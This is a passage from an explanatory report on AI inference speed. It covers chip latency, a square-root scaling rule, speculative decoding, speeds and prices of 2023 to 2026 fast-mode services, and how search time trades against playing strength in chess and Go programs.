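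Real delays can be longer. Epoch AI notes that one standard Nvidia method for combining results across eight H100s takes 30 microseconds even for a single byte. Erdil's detailed model uses a faster method, with a minimum delay of 6.8 microseconds, and adds 4 microseconds for starting each multiplication. Over 320 multiplications, these two delays alone add up to 3.5 milliseconds.

Fixed delays are noticeable even on a single chip. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) timed several small models, each serving one user at a time, on four types of Nvidia chip. On the L4, a cheap chip with slow memory, a 7-billion-weight model ran at about 81% of the speed the memory allowed. The H100 has 11 times the memory bandwidth but was only about four times faster. It took 14.83 milliseconds per token, although reading the weights should have taken 3.93.

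Chen attributed the gap to the time that the main processor spends starting the many small operations in a pass. To test this, he recorded the whole sequence of operations and had the chip replay it with a single command. The H100 became 1.26 times faster, and the L4's speed hardly changed. That supports the explanation, but the change removed only about 28% of the gap, and the H100 still took nearly 12 milliseconds. Chen used general-purpose software, and a provider with specially written code might do better.

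### A model four times larger

Erdil's formula leads to a simple rule for how speed depends on size. With the best number of chips, the time per token for a large model is approximately

$$T_{\min} \approx 3\,(4L \times 1\,\mu\text{s})^{2/3} \times \left(\frac{\text{size of the weights}}{\text{memory bandwidth}}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Larger models usually have more layers as well as wider ones, and in practice the number of layers grows roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights. Suppose a developer builds a model with four times as many weights:

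- The number of layers rises by 4<sup>1/4</sup>, or 1.41 times, which makes a pass 1.41<sup>2/3</sup> = 1.26 times longer.
- The extra weights make it another 4<sup>1/3</sup> = 1.59 times longer.
- Together they double the time, since 1.26 × 1.59 = 2.

Speed therefore falls with the square root of the number of weights, so a model that wrote 100 tokens a second would write 50 at four times the size. Speed rises only with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so the developer would need eight times the bandwidth to get back to 100. Under Steinhardt's rule, where only the number of layers matters, the larger model would slow to about 71 tokens a second.

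The measurements that Erdil cites fit the square-root rule well. Google researchers reported best times of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for versions of the PaLM model with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights. Given the smallest model's time, the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. The evidence also fits the cube-root rule, which predicts that Groq's chips should produce text almost three times as fast as an H100 because they have about 24 times the memory bandwidth. Erdil found that they were usually two to three times as fast as the best Nvidia service.

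Erdil acknowledges that the fit is partly luck, because the simple model leaves out several things that slow down large models and they happen to roughly cancel out. The simple model also assumes short texts. When texts are long, the chips spend much of their time reading users' records, and faster memory helps more than the cube root suggests.

The rule applies to models that use all their weights for every token. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which most of the weights belong to separate blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. A developer can make such a model much larger without adding much arithmetic per token. The chips also have fewer weights to read, but this saving shrinks as the batch grows, because different users' tokens need different experts. If each token uses one expert in eight at random, a batch of 32 tokens leaves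 each expert unused only about 1.4% of the time, so the chips read almost the whole model. Serving one user at a time keeps the full saving, but at a much higher price per token.

### Speculative decoding

Providers can also get more than one token from each pass of the large model. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, introduced a way to do this without retraining the model. It relies on the fact that a model can process tokens in parallel once they exist, as it does with a prompt. The method works as follows:

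1. A small, fast model (the draft model) guesses the next few tokens, say five, one after another.
2. The large model checks all five in a single forward pass, which gives the probability it would have assigned to each.
3. The software goes through the guesses in order. If the large model gives a token at least as high a probability as the small model did, the software keeps it. If the large model gives it a lower one, the software keeps it only some of the time, with a probability equal to the large model's figure divided by the small model's.
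4. At the first rejection, the software throws away that token and everything after it. It then picks a replacement from the tokens that the small model had rated too low.
5. If all five guesses survive, the same pass also supplies a sixth token.

The rule for keeping tokens gives the text exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone. Suppose the large model would choose "cat" 60% of the time and "dog" 40%, while the small model guesses "cat" 80% of the time and "dog" 20%. The software always keeps "dog" but keeps "cat" only three-quarters of the time (60/80), so it accepts "cat" in 60% of cases and "dog" in 20%. In the other 20%, it rejects "cat" and replaces it with "dog", the only word that the small model guesses too rarely, which brings the totals to 60% "cat" and 40% "dog".

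The gain depends on how often the large model accepts the guesses. If each guess has the same chance *α* of acceptance, and the small model makes *γ* guesses at a time, a pass yields on average

$$\frac{1 - \alpha^{\gamma+1}}{1 - \alpha}$$

tokens. With an acceptance rate of 80% and five guesses, that is 3.7. The chips still read the large model's weights only once and go through one set of network delays, so if the small model took no time at all, text would come 3.7 times faster. The extra work is mostly arithmetic, about 1.6 times as much per token, which costs little when the calculating circuits would otherwise be idle.

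Running the small model does take time, though. Leviathan and his colleagues tested the method on T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion weights, using three smaller models to make the guesses. The smallest, with 77 million weights, made translation and summarisation 2.3 to 3.4 times faster. In one translation test, a draft model ten times that size raised the acceptance rate from 75% to 82%, but it was so much slower that the overall speedup fell from 3.4 times to 1.7 times.

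The square-root rule helps explain why the gain is often closer to double. A draft model with 8 billion weights is about 50 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion, but only about seven times faster. Five guesses therefore take 0.7 times as long as one pass of the large model. Guessing and checking together yield 3.7 tokens in the time of 1.7 passes, a speedup of about 2.2. Erdil's detailed model gives a similar result, with speed rising from 35 to 71 tokens a second at roughly the same cost per token. For Llama 3 70B, which is closer in size to the draft model, speed rises only from 69 to 95 tokens a second.

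Researchers have limited room to improve the rule for accepting guesses. *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm* (2024) proves that no other method of this accept-or-reject type can reject fewer tokens while preserving the large model's probabilities. Researchers have had more room to improve the guesses themselves. *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding* (2026), for example, compares ways to train the draft model directly for longer runs of accepted tokens.

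### How close are the limits to human speed?

The simple version of Erdil's model gives maximum speeds on H100s, without speculative decoding, of 86 tokens a second for the largest PaLM and 56 for GPT-4. The GPT-4 figure is based on unofficial reports of its design. Both speeds are far above reading speed, which is about 7 tokens a second, but below the 93 tokens a second of inner speech spelled out in full. Measured against inner speech, the largest models ran at around human speed on that generation of chips.

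Nothing suggests this limit is permanent. Davies and colleagues calculated that 128 chips with existing memory technology could run Llama 3.1 405B at over 700 tokens a second for one user. Memory with about four times the bandwidth, or designs that keep the model in memory on the chips, would raise that to between 1,500 and 2,800, even with texts of 128,000 tokens. They concluded that hardware could easily pass 2,000 tokens a second, but 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter texts or new algorithms.

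These figures assume that chips can combine their results in 1.5 microseconds or less, and they leave out software delays. Erdil's detailed model allows at least 10.8 microseconds for starting a multiplication and combining its results. That difference explains why Davies and his colleagues expect quadrupling memory bandwidth to make text generation about three times faster, while Erdil's cube-root rule predicts only a 1.6-fold speedup. The higher speeds require shorter delays between chips as well as faster memory.

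Size could still make early human-level systems slow. If the first one were an ordinary model with a hundred times as many weights as a current model that writes 60 tokens a second, then by the square-root rule it would write about 6 tokens a second on the same hardware, roughly as fast as people read. Erdil found that each new generation of Nvidia chips raised speed by only about 25% at the same cost per token. At that rate, it would take about ten generations of chips to reverse a tenfold slowdown.

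But 60 tokens a second is a compromise between speed and cost, and the provider of a very valuable system could accept a higher cost to run it faster. If the smaller model ran at 750 tokens a second on specialised chips, and the square-root rule held there too, the larger one would still write 75 tokens, or about 56 words, a second.

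## How fast do the strongest models run now, and what does more speed cost?

OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote about 8 tokens a second in April 2023, a few weeks after its release, according to tests that Steinhardt published with his 2023 forecast. A colleague asked the model to count up from one, stopped it after a set number of tokens, and compared shorter runs with longer ones to exclude the delay before the first token. By the time the forecast appeared, GPT-4 was writing about 12 tokens a second, not quite twice as fast as people read.

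The leading models of 2026 are several times faster than that in their standard service, and OpenAI and Anthropic both sell faster versions at a higher price.

### Speeds from 2023 to 2026

The companies advertise their fast services as multiples of a standard speed they seldom publish, but outsiders have measured some of these speeds. Edwards (2026), in *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips*, gave 68.2 tokens a second for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Fast mode* offers up to 2.5 times the standard speed on its newer Opus models. Opus 4.6 had the same option in February 2026, which would have raised its speed to up to about 170 tokens a second. *The Sol Also Rises*, a newsletter post, put the fast speed of the later Opus 4.8 at about 150 tokens a second.

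In *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, written for the chip maker Cerebras, Er (2026) calculated that OpenAI's Ultrafast service was 11 times as fast as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and five times as fast as Opus 4.8 in fast mode. Ultrafast runs at up to 750 tokens a second, which implies about 68 tokens a second for Fable 5 and 150 for Opus 4.8 in fast mode, in agreement with the newsletter.

OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, in September. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* gives a median of 84 tokens a second for the paid fast version, measured on requests that Vercel passes on for its customers. At the end of September OpenAI added an Ultrafast version, which writes up to 300 tokens a second in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, or up to eight times the standard speed, according to IT之家's *最高每秒 300 个词元* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site. Those figures would put Astra's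 standard speed at about 38 tokens a second. Dividing Vercel's 84 by the 2.5-times speedup that OpenAI advertises for fast mode gives a similar estimate of 34.

| Date | Model and service | Tokens a second | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | GPT-4 | 8 | Test in Steinhardt's forecast |
| Mid-2023 | GPT-4 | 12 | Tracking data in Steinhardt's forecast |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 68 | Edwards |
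| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, fast | up to 170 | Calculated from Anthropic's multiple |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller model | over 1,000 | Company's own figure |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, fast | about 150 | *The Sol Also Rises* |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | about 54 | Calculated from OpenAI's figures |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | Company's own figure |
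| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard | about 34 to 38 | Calculated, as above |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, fast | 84 | Vercel, live traffic |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | up to 300 | Company's own figure, from IT之家 |

Fast mode may not reach the "up to" speeds in this table. At 2.5 times the standard speed, GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about 134 tokens a second, but OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* guarantees large customers only more than 80. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* offers no guarantee for Astra's fast mode.

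Speed also depends on how a request reaches the model. WorkOS, a software company, timed whole coding runs through OpenAI's programming interface and through a Codex login. Runs through the programming interface averaged 39.2 output tokens a second, pauses included, while those through the Codex login averaged 28.1 and took 1.44 times as long. The test had only four runs in each group, but the difference is as large as some customers get from paying for a faster tier.

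### A smaller model, or the same model served faster

Codex-Spark has the highest speed in the table, but this doesn't show that the strongest models have become faster. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) describes it as a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex, and a smaller model is faster on any hardware. Codex-Spark also does less on each task. By default it makes minimal edits and doesn't run software tests unless the user asks. OpenAI reports that it achieves strong results on two tests of programming skill in a fraction of the larger model's time, but doesn't claim that the two models are equally capable.

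OpenAI states that Ultrafast runs GPT-5.6 Sol itself, so the added speed comes with no loss of capability. Anthropic describes its fast mode as the same model in a faster configuration, with no change in intelligence. Outsiders can't inspect the weights to confirm either statement, but a clear drop in quality would be hard to hide from customers who run their own tests.

Edwards reported that Codex-Spark was roughly 15 times faster than its predecessor. Part of the gain came from using a smaller model and part from running it on Cerebras chips, which OpenAI had not used for a production model before. Six months later, Cerebras chips made GPT-5.6 Sol up to 14 times faster with no change to the model. The chips may therefore account for most of Codex-Spark's gain, but confirming that would require the speed of the full GPT-5.3-Codex on Cerebras chips, which OpenAI has not published.

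At these speeds, small delays elsewhere become noticeable. Vercel's customers typically wait 1.1 seconds for the first token from Astra's fast version. That wait hardly matters when a 500-token step takes 9 seconds to write, as it does at 54 tokens a second. At 1,000 tokens a second, the step takes half a second to write, and the wait is about twice as long. While preparing Codex-Spark, OpenAI found that it had to speed up the rest of its system too, so it cut the overhead of each round trip between the user's computer and its servers by 80% and the time to the first token by half. Anthropic's fast mode mostly speeds up writing and does little to shorten the initial wait.

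### Keeping the weights on the chip

The fast memory next to a chip's calculating circuits, called SRAM, holds little data because each bit takes up a lot of silicon. A bit of SRAM normally needs six transistors, while a bit in main memory needs one transistor and a capacitor.

Cerebras deals with the shortage of space by making an enormous chip. Chip makers normally cut a wafer, a disc of silicon about the size of a dinner plate, into dozens of chips. Cerebras keeps the wafer as one chip with 44 gigabytes of SRAM on it. According to Er, the weights stay there, so the chip never has to fetch them from outside.

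The strongest models are too big for one wafer. OpenAI does not publish the size of its models, but Meta's Llama 3.1 405B takes up 405 gigabytes at one byte per weight, which would fill more than nine wafers. The same weights fit in the main memory of six H100s, each a small fraction of the size of a wafer. The records of users' text also need room. The 36-gigabyte record in the earlier Mistral Large 2 example would take up most of another wafer.

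Each wafer holds some of the model's layers, and a token passes through the wafers in order. With ten wafers and one user, nine are idle at any moment. The provider can use the idle wafers to process other users' tokens, which need not slow anyone down. But it takes at least ten users to keep ten wafers busy, and the provider has to buy all ten before it can serve anyone.

This explains why the fast chips have not replaced the others. When OpenAI introduced Codex-Spark, it wrote that graphics processors are still the most cost-effective way to produce tokens for broad use, and that Cerebras's chips are for work that needs very short delays. But OpenAI has bought a lot of Cerebras's computing power. Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* put the deal at up to 750 megawatts.

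Some providers combine the two kinds of chip. Lagonsin (2026), in *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed*, reported a plan to run each phase of the work on whichever chip suits it best, at up to 3,000 tokens a second. The companies already run the combined system for private customers, but that speed is a target, not a measurement, and they did not name a model that would reach it.

Er claims that with this design, users no longer have to choose between speed and intelligence, and that it "scales smoothly with model size". OpenAI's services give some reason for doubt. In the Ultrafast tier, Astra runs at up to 300 tokens a second, less than half the speed of the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may be slower because it is larger or because OpenAI serves it differently, but customers who want the stronger model still have to accept a lower speed.

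Chip designers could go further and build a model's weights into the wiring, so the chip wouldn't have to read them from memory. Such a chip could run only the model it was made for, and leading models don't stay in use for long. Anthropic withdrew fast mode for Opus 4.7 in July 2026 and scheduled its withdrawal for Opus 4.8 in November. A chip that took a year to design and manufacture might arrive after customers had switched to a newer model.

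Diffusion language models reduce the number of passes instead. They start with a rough or blank version of a whole passage and refine all its tokens together, so a passage of 1,000 tokens might need 50 passes rather than 1,000. Developers have to train a model specially to work this way, so, as with Codex-Spark, its speed has to be compared with that of an ordinary model of the same quality. OpenAI attributes the speed of GPT-5.6 Sol to Cerebras's chips, and Anthropic attributes its own model's speed to the way it is configured, so the table's speed gains at constant capability don't depend on either idea.

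### What the prices imply

Under Steinhardt's rule, the cost per token rises with the square root of speed, so running a model 2.5 times faster should cost about 1.6 times as much per token.

Willison (2026), in *Claude*, reports that Anthropic launched fast mode for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. After a half-price introductory offer that ended within ten days, fast mode cost $150 per million output tokens, six times the standard $25. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic charged only twice the standard price for the same speedup. It kept that ratio for Fable 5.2 in November, and Zvi called this "a remarkably good deal" in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

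OpenAI's prices moved in the same direction. WorkOS noted that fast mode in Codex made GPT-5.6 run 1.5 times faster for 2.5 times the credits. OpenAI's *Fast mode* now offers up to 2.5 times the speed of GPT-5.6 Sol for twice the price.

| Service | Speedup, up to | Price multiple | Cost multiple under Steinhardt's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast | 2.5 | 6 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, fast | 2.5 | 2 | 1.6 |
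| Claude Fable 5.2, fast | 2.5 | 2 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 in Codex, earlier fast mode | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, fast | 2.5 | 2 | 1.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | 6 | 6 | 2.4 |

The more recent fast modes come fairly close to the rule. Erdil's formula, which includes the delays between chips, gives nearly the same answer for the earlier example of a 70-billion-weight model. Going from 4 H100s to 16 makes the model about 2.5 times as fast, raising its speed from 89 to about 220 tokens a second. If the number of users stays the same, four times as many chips produce 2.5 times as many tokens, so each token costs 4/2.5 = 1.6 times as much.

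In the same example, adding chips cannot get the model beyond about 235 tokens a second, 2.6 times its starting speed. OpenAI's and Anthropic's ordinary fast modes both stop at a speedup of 2.5, as one would expect if they were hitting a limit of this kind. The match with this example may well be a coincidence, because neither company has published its set-up. But it makes sense that a speedup of 6 or 14 would need different hardware. Steinhardt's rule describes using more of the same chips, so its figure of 2.4 for Ultrafast is probably not a good guide to what that service costs to run.

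Prices also don't reveal costs directly. OpenAI's list price for *GPT-6 Astra* is $50 per million output tokens in standard service. If those tokens cost OpenAI $20 to produce, it could double the price to $100 for fast mode and still break even with costs five times as high. Promotions change prices as well. OpenAI's rate card for business customers sets the Ultrafast price of the newer GPT-6.2 models at three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times after that, but the cost of running the chips is unlikely to double on 1 March. Some business customers also pay nothing extra for fast mode until the end of 2026.

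Prices are probably high partly because fast capacity is scarce. OpenAI opened Ultrafast to a small group of customers and tied wider access to its supply of chips. Anthropic sets a separate limit on fast mode, and its coding tool drops back to standard speed when a customer reaches it. If there isn't enough fast capacity to meet demand, the price depends on what the keenest customers will pay.

Even at six times the standard price, speed can be cheap compared with people's time. Suppose Astra has to write 200,000 tokens. The standard service, at 38 tokens a second, takes about 88 minutes and costs $10 for the output. Ultrafast, at six times the speed, takes about 15 minutes and costs $60. The customer pays $50 more to get the work 73 minutes sooner, or about $41 for each hour saved, not counting any charge for the text the model reads. Many firms would pay that if a lawyer or an engineer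 were waiting, but few would pay it for a job that runs overnight.

Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging and other work where a person is waiting, and standard speed for long tasks that the model carries out alone. A human-level system would be most useful on those long tasks, and many customers may choose to run them at standard speed even when a faster service exists.

### Have the gains gone into speed as well as capability?

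Since 2023, developers have made models both faster and more capable. GPT-5.6 Sol in standard service is 4.5 times as fast as GPT-4 was in mid-2023, Astra is about three times as fast, and both are far more capable. With Ultrafast, Sol is 62 times as fast as GPT-4 was, and Astra 25 times. The expectation of a slow start is most plausible if developers instead use every improvement in chips and software to make models more capable, and none to make them faster.

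Steinhardt's median forecast for 2030 was that models would write five times as fast as people think, or about 42 tokens a second by his measure. Claude Opus 4.6 passed that speed four years early. He gave only a one-in-four chance that a service using its chips as efficiently as possible would exceed 20 times human speed, or 169 tokens a second. No standard service in the table is that fast. But he correctly predicted that customers could get far higher speeds by paying more. Ultrafast runs at about 89 times his measure of human thinking speed.

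Speed has not risen steadily, however. In fast mode, OpenAI guarantees at least 80 tokens a second for GPT-4o (2024), 50 for GPT-5 (2025) and 80 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are minimums, not measured speeds, but they suggest that OpenAI accepted a slower model to get a better one and regained the speed later. Anthropic seems to have done something similar. Zvi describes Fable 5.1 as slow, and Anthropic states that its successor produces text up to 30% faster. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* put the successor's price around 20% lower.

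The strongest models now write more tokens too, because they tend to reason before answering, while GPT-4 usually started its answer straight away. At its mid-2023 speed, GPT-4 needed 42 seconds to write an answer of 500 tokens. A model that writes 54 tokens a second but first reasons for 5,000 tokens takes 102 seconds for an answer of the same length. The answer may be much better, but the user waits more than twice as long for it. Developers can shorten the reasoning again. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new Astra used 22% fewer output tokens than the previous one on the company's internal test of professional work, and scored 6.2 percentage points higher. At the same token speed, the reduction in tokens alone would make the writing 1.28 times faster.

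For the first human-level systems, the time between a model's release and its fast version may matter more than the average trend. In June 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and, in the same post, its plan to run the model at 750 tokens a second. It opened a preview of the fast version seven weeks later. Astra's Ultrafast version came less than four weeks after the model. If a human-level system were similar enough to current models to run on the same hardware, customers with access could have a fast version within a month or two. Access would be limited at first, though. Among OpenAI's individual plans, only the $500 tier includes Astra's Ultrafast version.

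## How does tree search trade time for strength in chess and Go?

A developer can use extra computing power to work longer on each problem and get a better answer, instead of getting the same answer sooner. Board games offer the clearest measurements of this tradeoff because programs can play the same game at many speeds, and ratings show how much stronger extra time makes them.

### Looking ahead

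A chess player usually has about 35 legal moves. Each leads to a new position in which the opponent has about 35 replies, so one move by each side can lead to some 1,200 positions. Programmers call this branching structure a tree. Looking *d* half-moves ahead, where a half-move is one player's turn, means examining about 35<sup>*d*</sup> positions:

| Half-moves ahead | Positions | Time at a million positions a second |
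|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | about a thousandth of a second |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 1.5 seconds |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 31 minutes |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 26 days |

Go has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, so looking just four half-moves ahead already means nearly 4 billion positions.

Programs cannot follow every line to the end of the game, so they stop at some depth and estimate who is winning, for example by counting the pieces each side has left. They then work backwards through the tree, assuming that each player will choose their best move.

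Most chess programs save time with a method called alpha-beta pruning. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level. It tries a second move and finds that the opponent's first reply wins the program's queen. The second move is worse, so the program doesn't need to look at the other 34 replies. If it always tried the best moves first, it could look eight half-moves ahead by examining about 3 million positions instead of 2.3 trillion. But looking two half-moves further would still take 35 times as long.

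### Monte Carlo tree search

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, introduced in 2017, and AlphaZero, its successor for chess, shogi and Go, examine far fewer positions and choose them more carefully. Both use a neural network to evaluate positions. In one forward pass, the network gives each legal move a probability, which shows how promising the move looks, and gives the position a value from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

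Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how AlphaGo Zero uses the network in a Monte Carlo tree search. The search consists of many short simulations, each with four steps:

1. **Select.** The program starts at the current position and follows the moves with the highest scores until it reaches a position it hasn't examined yet.
2. **Expand.** It adds that position to the tree, with a branch for each legal move.
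3. **Evaluate.** It runs the network once on the new position to get the move probabilities and the value.
4. **Back up.** It returns along the path, adding one to the visit count of each move and updating the move's average value.

When the time is up, the program plays the move it has visited most often.

The score in the first step is

$$\text{score}(a) = Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1 + N(a)}.$$

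*Q*(*a*) is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through move *a*. *P*(*a*) is the probability the network gave the move, *N*(*a*) is its visit count, and the sum is the total number of visits to all moves from that position. The constant *c* sets how much the program explores. The second term is a bonus for moves with a high probability but few visits, and it shrinks as a move's visits increase.

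Suppose a player has three moves, the search has run 100 simulations, and *c* is 1:

| Move | Network's probability | Visits | Average value | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 80 | 0.20 | 0.6 × 10 / 81 = 0.074 | 0.274 |
| B | 0.30 | 15 | 0.10 | 0.3 × 10 / 16 = 0.188 | **0.288** |
| C | 0.10 | 5 | −0.05 | 0.1 × 10 / 6 = 0.167 | 0.117 |

Move A has the best average, but the program selects B because it has examined B much less. If the new position is bad, with a value of −0.54, B's average falls to 0.06 and its score to 0.237, so the next simulation goes back to A. If the value is +0.58, B's average rises to 0.13 and the program tries B again.

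The network's values are sometimes wrong, and averaging many of them helps cancel the errors. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) contrast this with alpha-beta search, which can carry the largest error back to the choice of move.

Each selection depends on the results of earlier simulations, so the search is mostly sequential, although programs can run some simulations in parallel. In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move in about 0.4 seconds, or one every quarter of a millisecond. Twice as many simulations would take about twice as long.

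### What search adds to a fixed network

Elo ratings measure the strength of players by their results against each other. If one player is rated *D* points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half, is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}.$$

A lead of 200 points means about 76%, and a lead of 400 about 91%.

DeepMind rated several versions of its Go program at five seconds per move. It also rated AlphaGo Zero's network alone, which played the move with the highest probability after one forward pass.

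| Program | Hardware | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | one forward pass per move | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 176 graphics processors | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 48 of Google's AI chips | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 4 of Google's AI chips | 5,185 |

Search added 2,130 points to the same network's rating. At the simulation rate used in training, five seconds would allow about 20,000 simulations, a little over 14 doublings from a single pass. The average gain was therefore about 150 points per doubling.

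The blog post *truth from zero* (2017) puts AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185 more than 1,500 points above the best human rating, which would therefore be somewhat under 3,700. On these figures, the network alone was roughly 600 points weaker than the best person. If every doubling of the number of simulations had added 150 points, about 20 simulations would have closed the gap, in around 5 milliseconds. The gain per doubling was probably not so even, and ratings for people and programs may not match exactly. But even a hundred times as many simulations would have taken only half a second, so the search AlphaGo Zero needed to beat the best players didn't have to be slow.

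In chess, the gains from extra time shrink as programs get stronger. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) tested a program on a graphics card for home computers. Its network alone had a rating of 1,658. With 100,000 searches per move, which took an estimated five seconds or less, the rating was 3,251. Most of the increase came early:

- The first 10,000 searches added 1,456 points, about 110 per doubling.
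- Going from 10,000 to 100,000 added 137 points, about 41 per doubling.

A player with a 41-point lead is expected to score 56%. If the program kept gaining 41 points with each doubling of its thinking time, another 400 points would take almost ten more doublings, which would raise the time per move from five seconds to more than an hour. A system could therefore be very slow if it reached human level only after many doublings, but it could still be fast if it needed only a few.

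The slowdown may be partly due to chess itself. Strong players draw most of their games, and Silver, Hubert and colleagues note that this compresses the rating scale. The program also examined more positions in parallel in its largest searches, which saves time but can make each search a little less useful.

Weaker programs can gain slowly from search too. In *CHSM8* (2026), search raised the rating of a chess model called ChessLFM from 1,687 to 2,001 but increased its time per move from 24 to 759 milliseconds, a gain of about 63 points per doubling of time. In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025), a search of 100 simulations raised one small network's rating from 1,075 to 1,186 and another's from 1,467 to 1,469. Tree search relies on the network to evaluate the positions it reaches, so more simulations may help very little if those evaluations are poor.

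### Training in place of search

A developer can also make a program stronger by training its network for longer. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much search this extra training could replace in Hex, a game where two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect their own two sides. Changing the size of the board makes the game easier or harder.

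Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. He saved 2,800 copies of them during training and had the copies play one another. To fix the scale, he gave a rating of zero to MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes.

Between random and perfect play, ten times as much training computation added about 500 points. A player with twice its opponent's training computation won about two-thirds of the time. Perfect play required seven times as much computation for each one-step increase in board size, such as from 8 × 8 to 9 × 9.

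These tests all used a search of 64 positions per move. Jones then took networks for the 9 × 9 board and varied the search from one position, which means using the network alone, to 512. He found that ten times more training could replace about fifteen times more search without any loss of strength. In symbols,

$$\text{search computation} \propto (\text{training computation})^{-1.18},$$

because 10<sup>1.18</sup> is about 15. Suppose a network needs a search of 512 positions to reach a certain strength. With ten times the training, a network of the same size would need about 34, and with a hundred times, only two or three. A little more training would make search unnecessary.

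Jones was surprised, because he had expected computation during play to be much cheaper than during training. He suggested that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network's play in every position it might meet. But a developer pays for training once and for search on every move.

A human-level system might need so much search that it takes 15 times as long as a person. If its developer increased training tenfold over two years, and the rate from Hex applied, the system would then be as fast as the person. Another tenfold increase would make it 15 times as fast as the person, if search still took up nearly all its time.

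There is little reason to expect exactly the same rate elsewhere. Jones's networks were tiny, and training one to play perfectly on the largest board took less than three hours on one graphics card. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found a similar relation between training and strength in Connect Four and Pentago, but that finding doesn't show how much search the training replaces.

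*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) suggests that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero might have become stronger with the same training compute if their networks had been up to 100 times larger, provided the pattern found in Connect Four and Pentago also held for Go and chess. But larger networks take longer to run, so when each move has a time limit, a smaller network that leaves time for more search may be the better choice.

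### Chess in 1997

IBM's Deep Blue became the first machine to beat a world chess champion in a match when it defeated Garry Kasparov in May 1997. It was an expensive supercomputer with 480 specialised chess chips and could examine about 200 million positions a second. It played under the same time limits as Kasparov, so it needed no more time than a person to play at that level.

Ordinary computers were much weaker at the same speed. In the discussion under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil put the ratings of chess programs on commercial hardware in that period at 2,400 to 2,500, compared with about 2,800 for Kasparov. If each doubling of time had added 60 points, similar to ChessLFM's gain, a home computer would have needed 32 to 100 times as long to match Kasparov, or between an hour and a half and five hours per move instead of three minutes.

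This is a rough calculation, and it may be too generous to the home computer. A machine of the time might have had 16 megabytes of memory, which would have limited how much of a long search it could store and reuse. Each doubling of search time would probably have added less strength as the search became deeper. The computer also might not have won if Kasparov had been given five hours per move too, because good players use extra time to study the few lines that matter. The example shows only that a slow machine with five hours per move might match what a person does in three minutes.

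Ordinary computers caught up with Deep Blue within about a decade. In 2003, Kasparov drew matches against two commercial programs, Deep Junior and X3D Fritz. In 2006, Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2 on a computer with two standard processors. It examined about 8 million positions a second, one twenty-fifth as many as Deep Blue. In 2009, Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament in Buenos Aires on a mobile phone with a performance rating of 2,898, while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second. Faster chips explain part of this progress, but the phone examined less than one ten-thousandth as many positions a second as Deep Blue, so the programs must also have become much better at choosing which positions to examine and judging them.

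Erdil argued that people only say a computer has mastered a task once it beats the best humans at normal speed. This was a response to the objection that computers have been much faster than people at every task they have mastered. Nobody announced in 1997 that home computers could play chess at world-champion level if given several hours per move. That slower stage was easy to overlook because a computer that takes hours over each move is of little use in a chess match.

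### Putting the search into the network

AlphaZero's network improves by training on the results of the searches it guides. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and a search of 800 simulations, the number AlphaZero used in training, visits them 200, 580 and 20 times. Those visits are 25%, 72.5% and 2.5% of the total. Training shifts the network's probabilities towards these percentages, so that in similar positions it will rate the second move highest after a single pass. The next search starts from these better probabilities and can improve on them again.

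The program also learns from who won. For each position, training reduces

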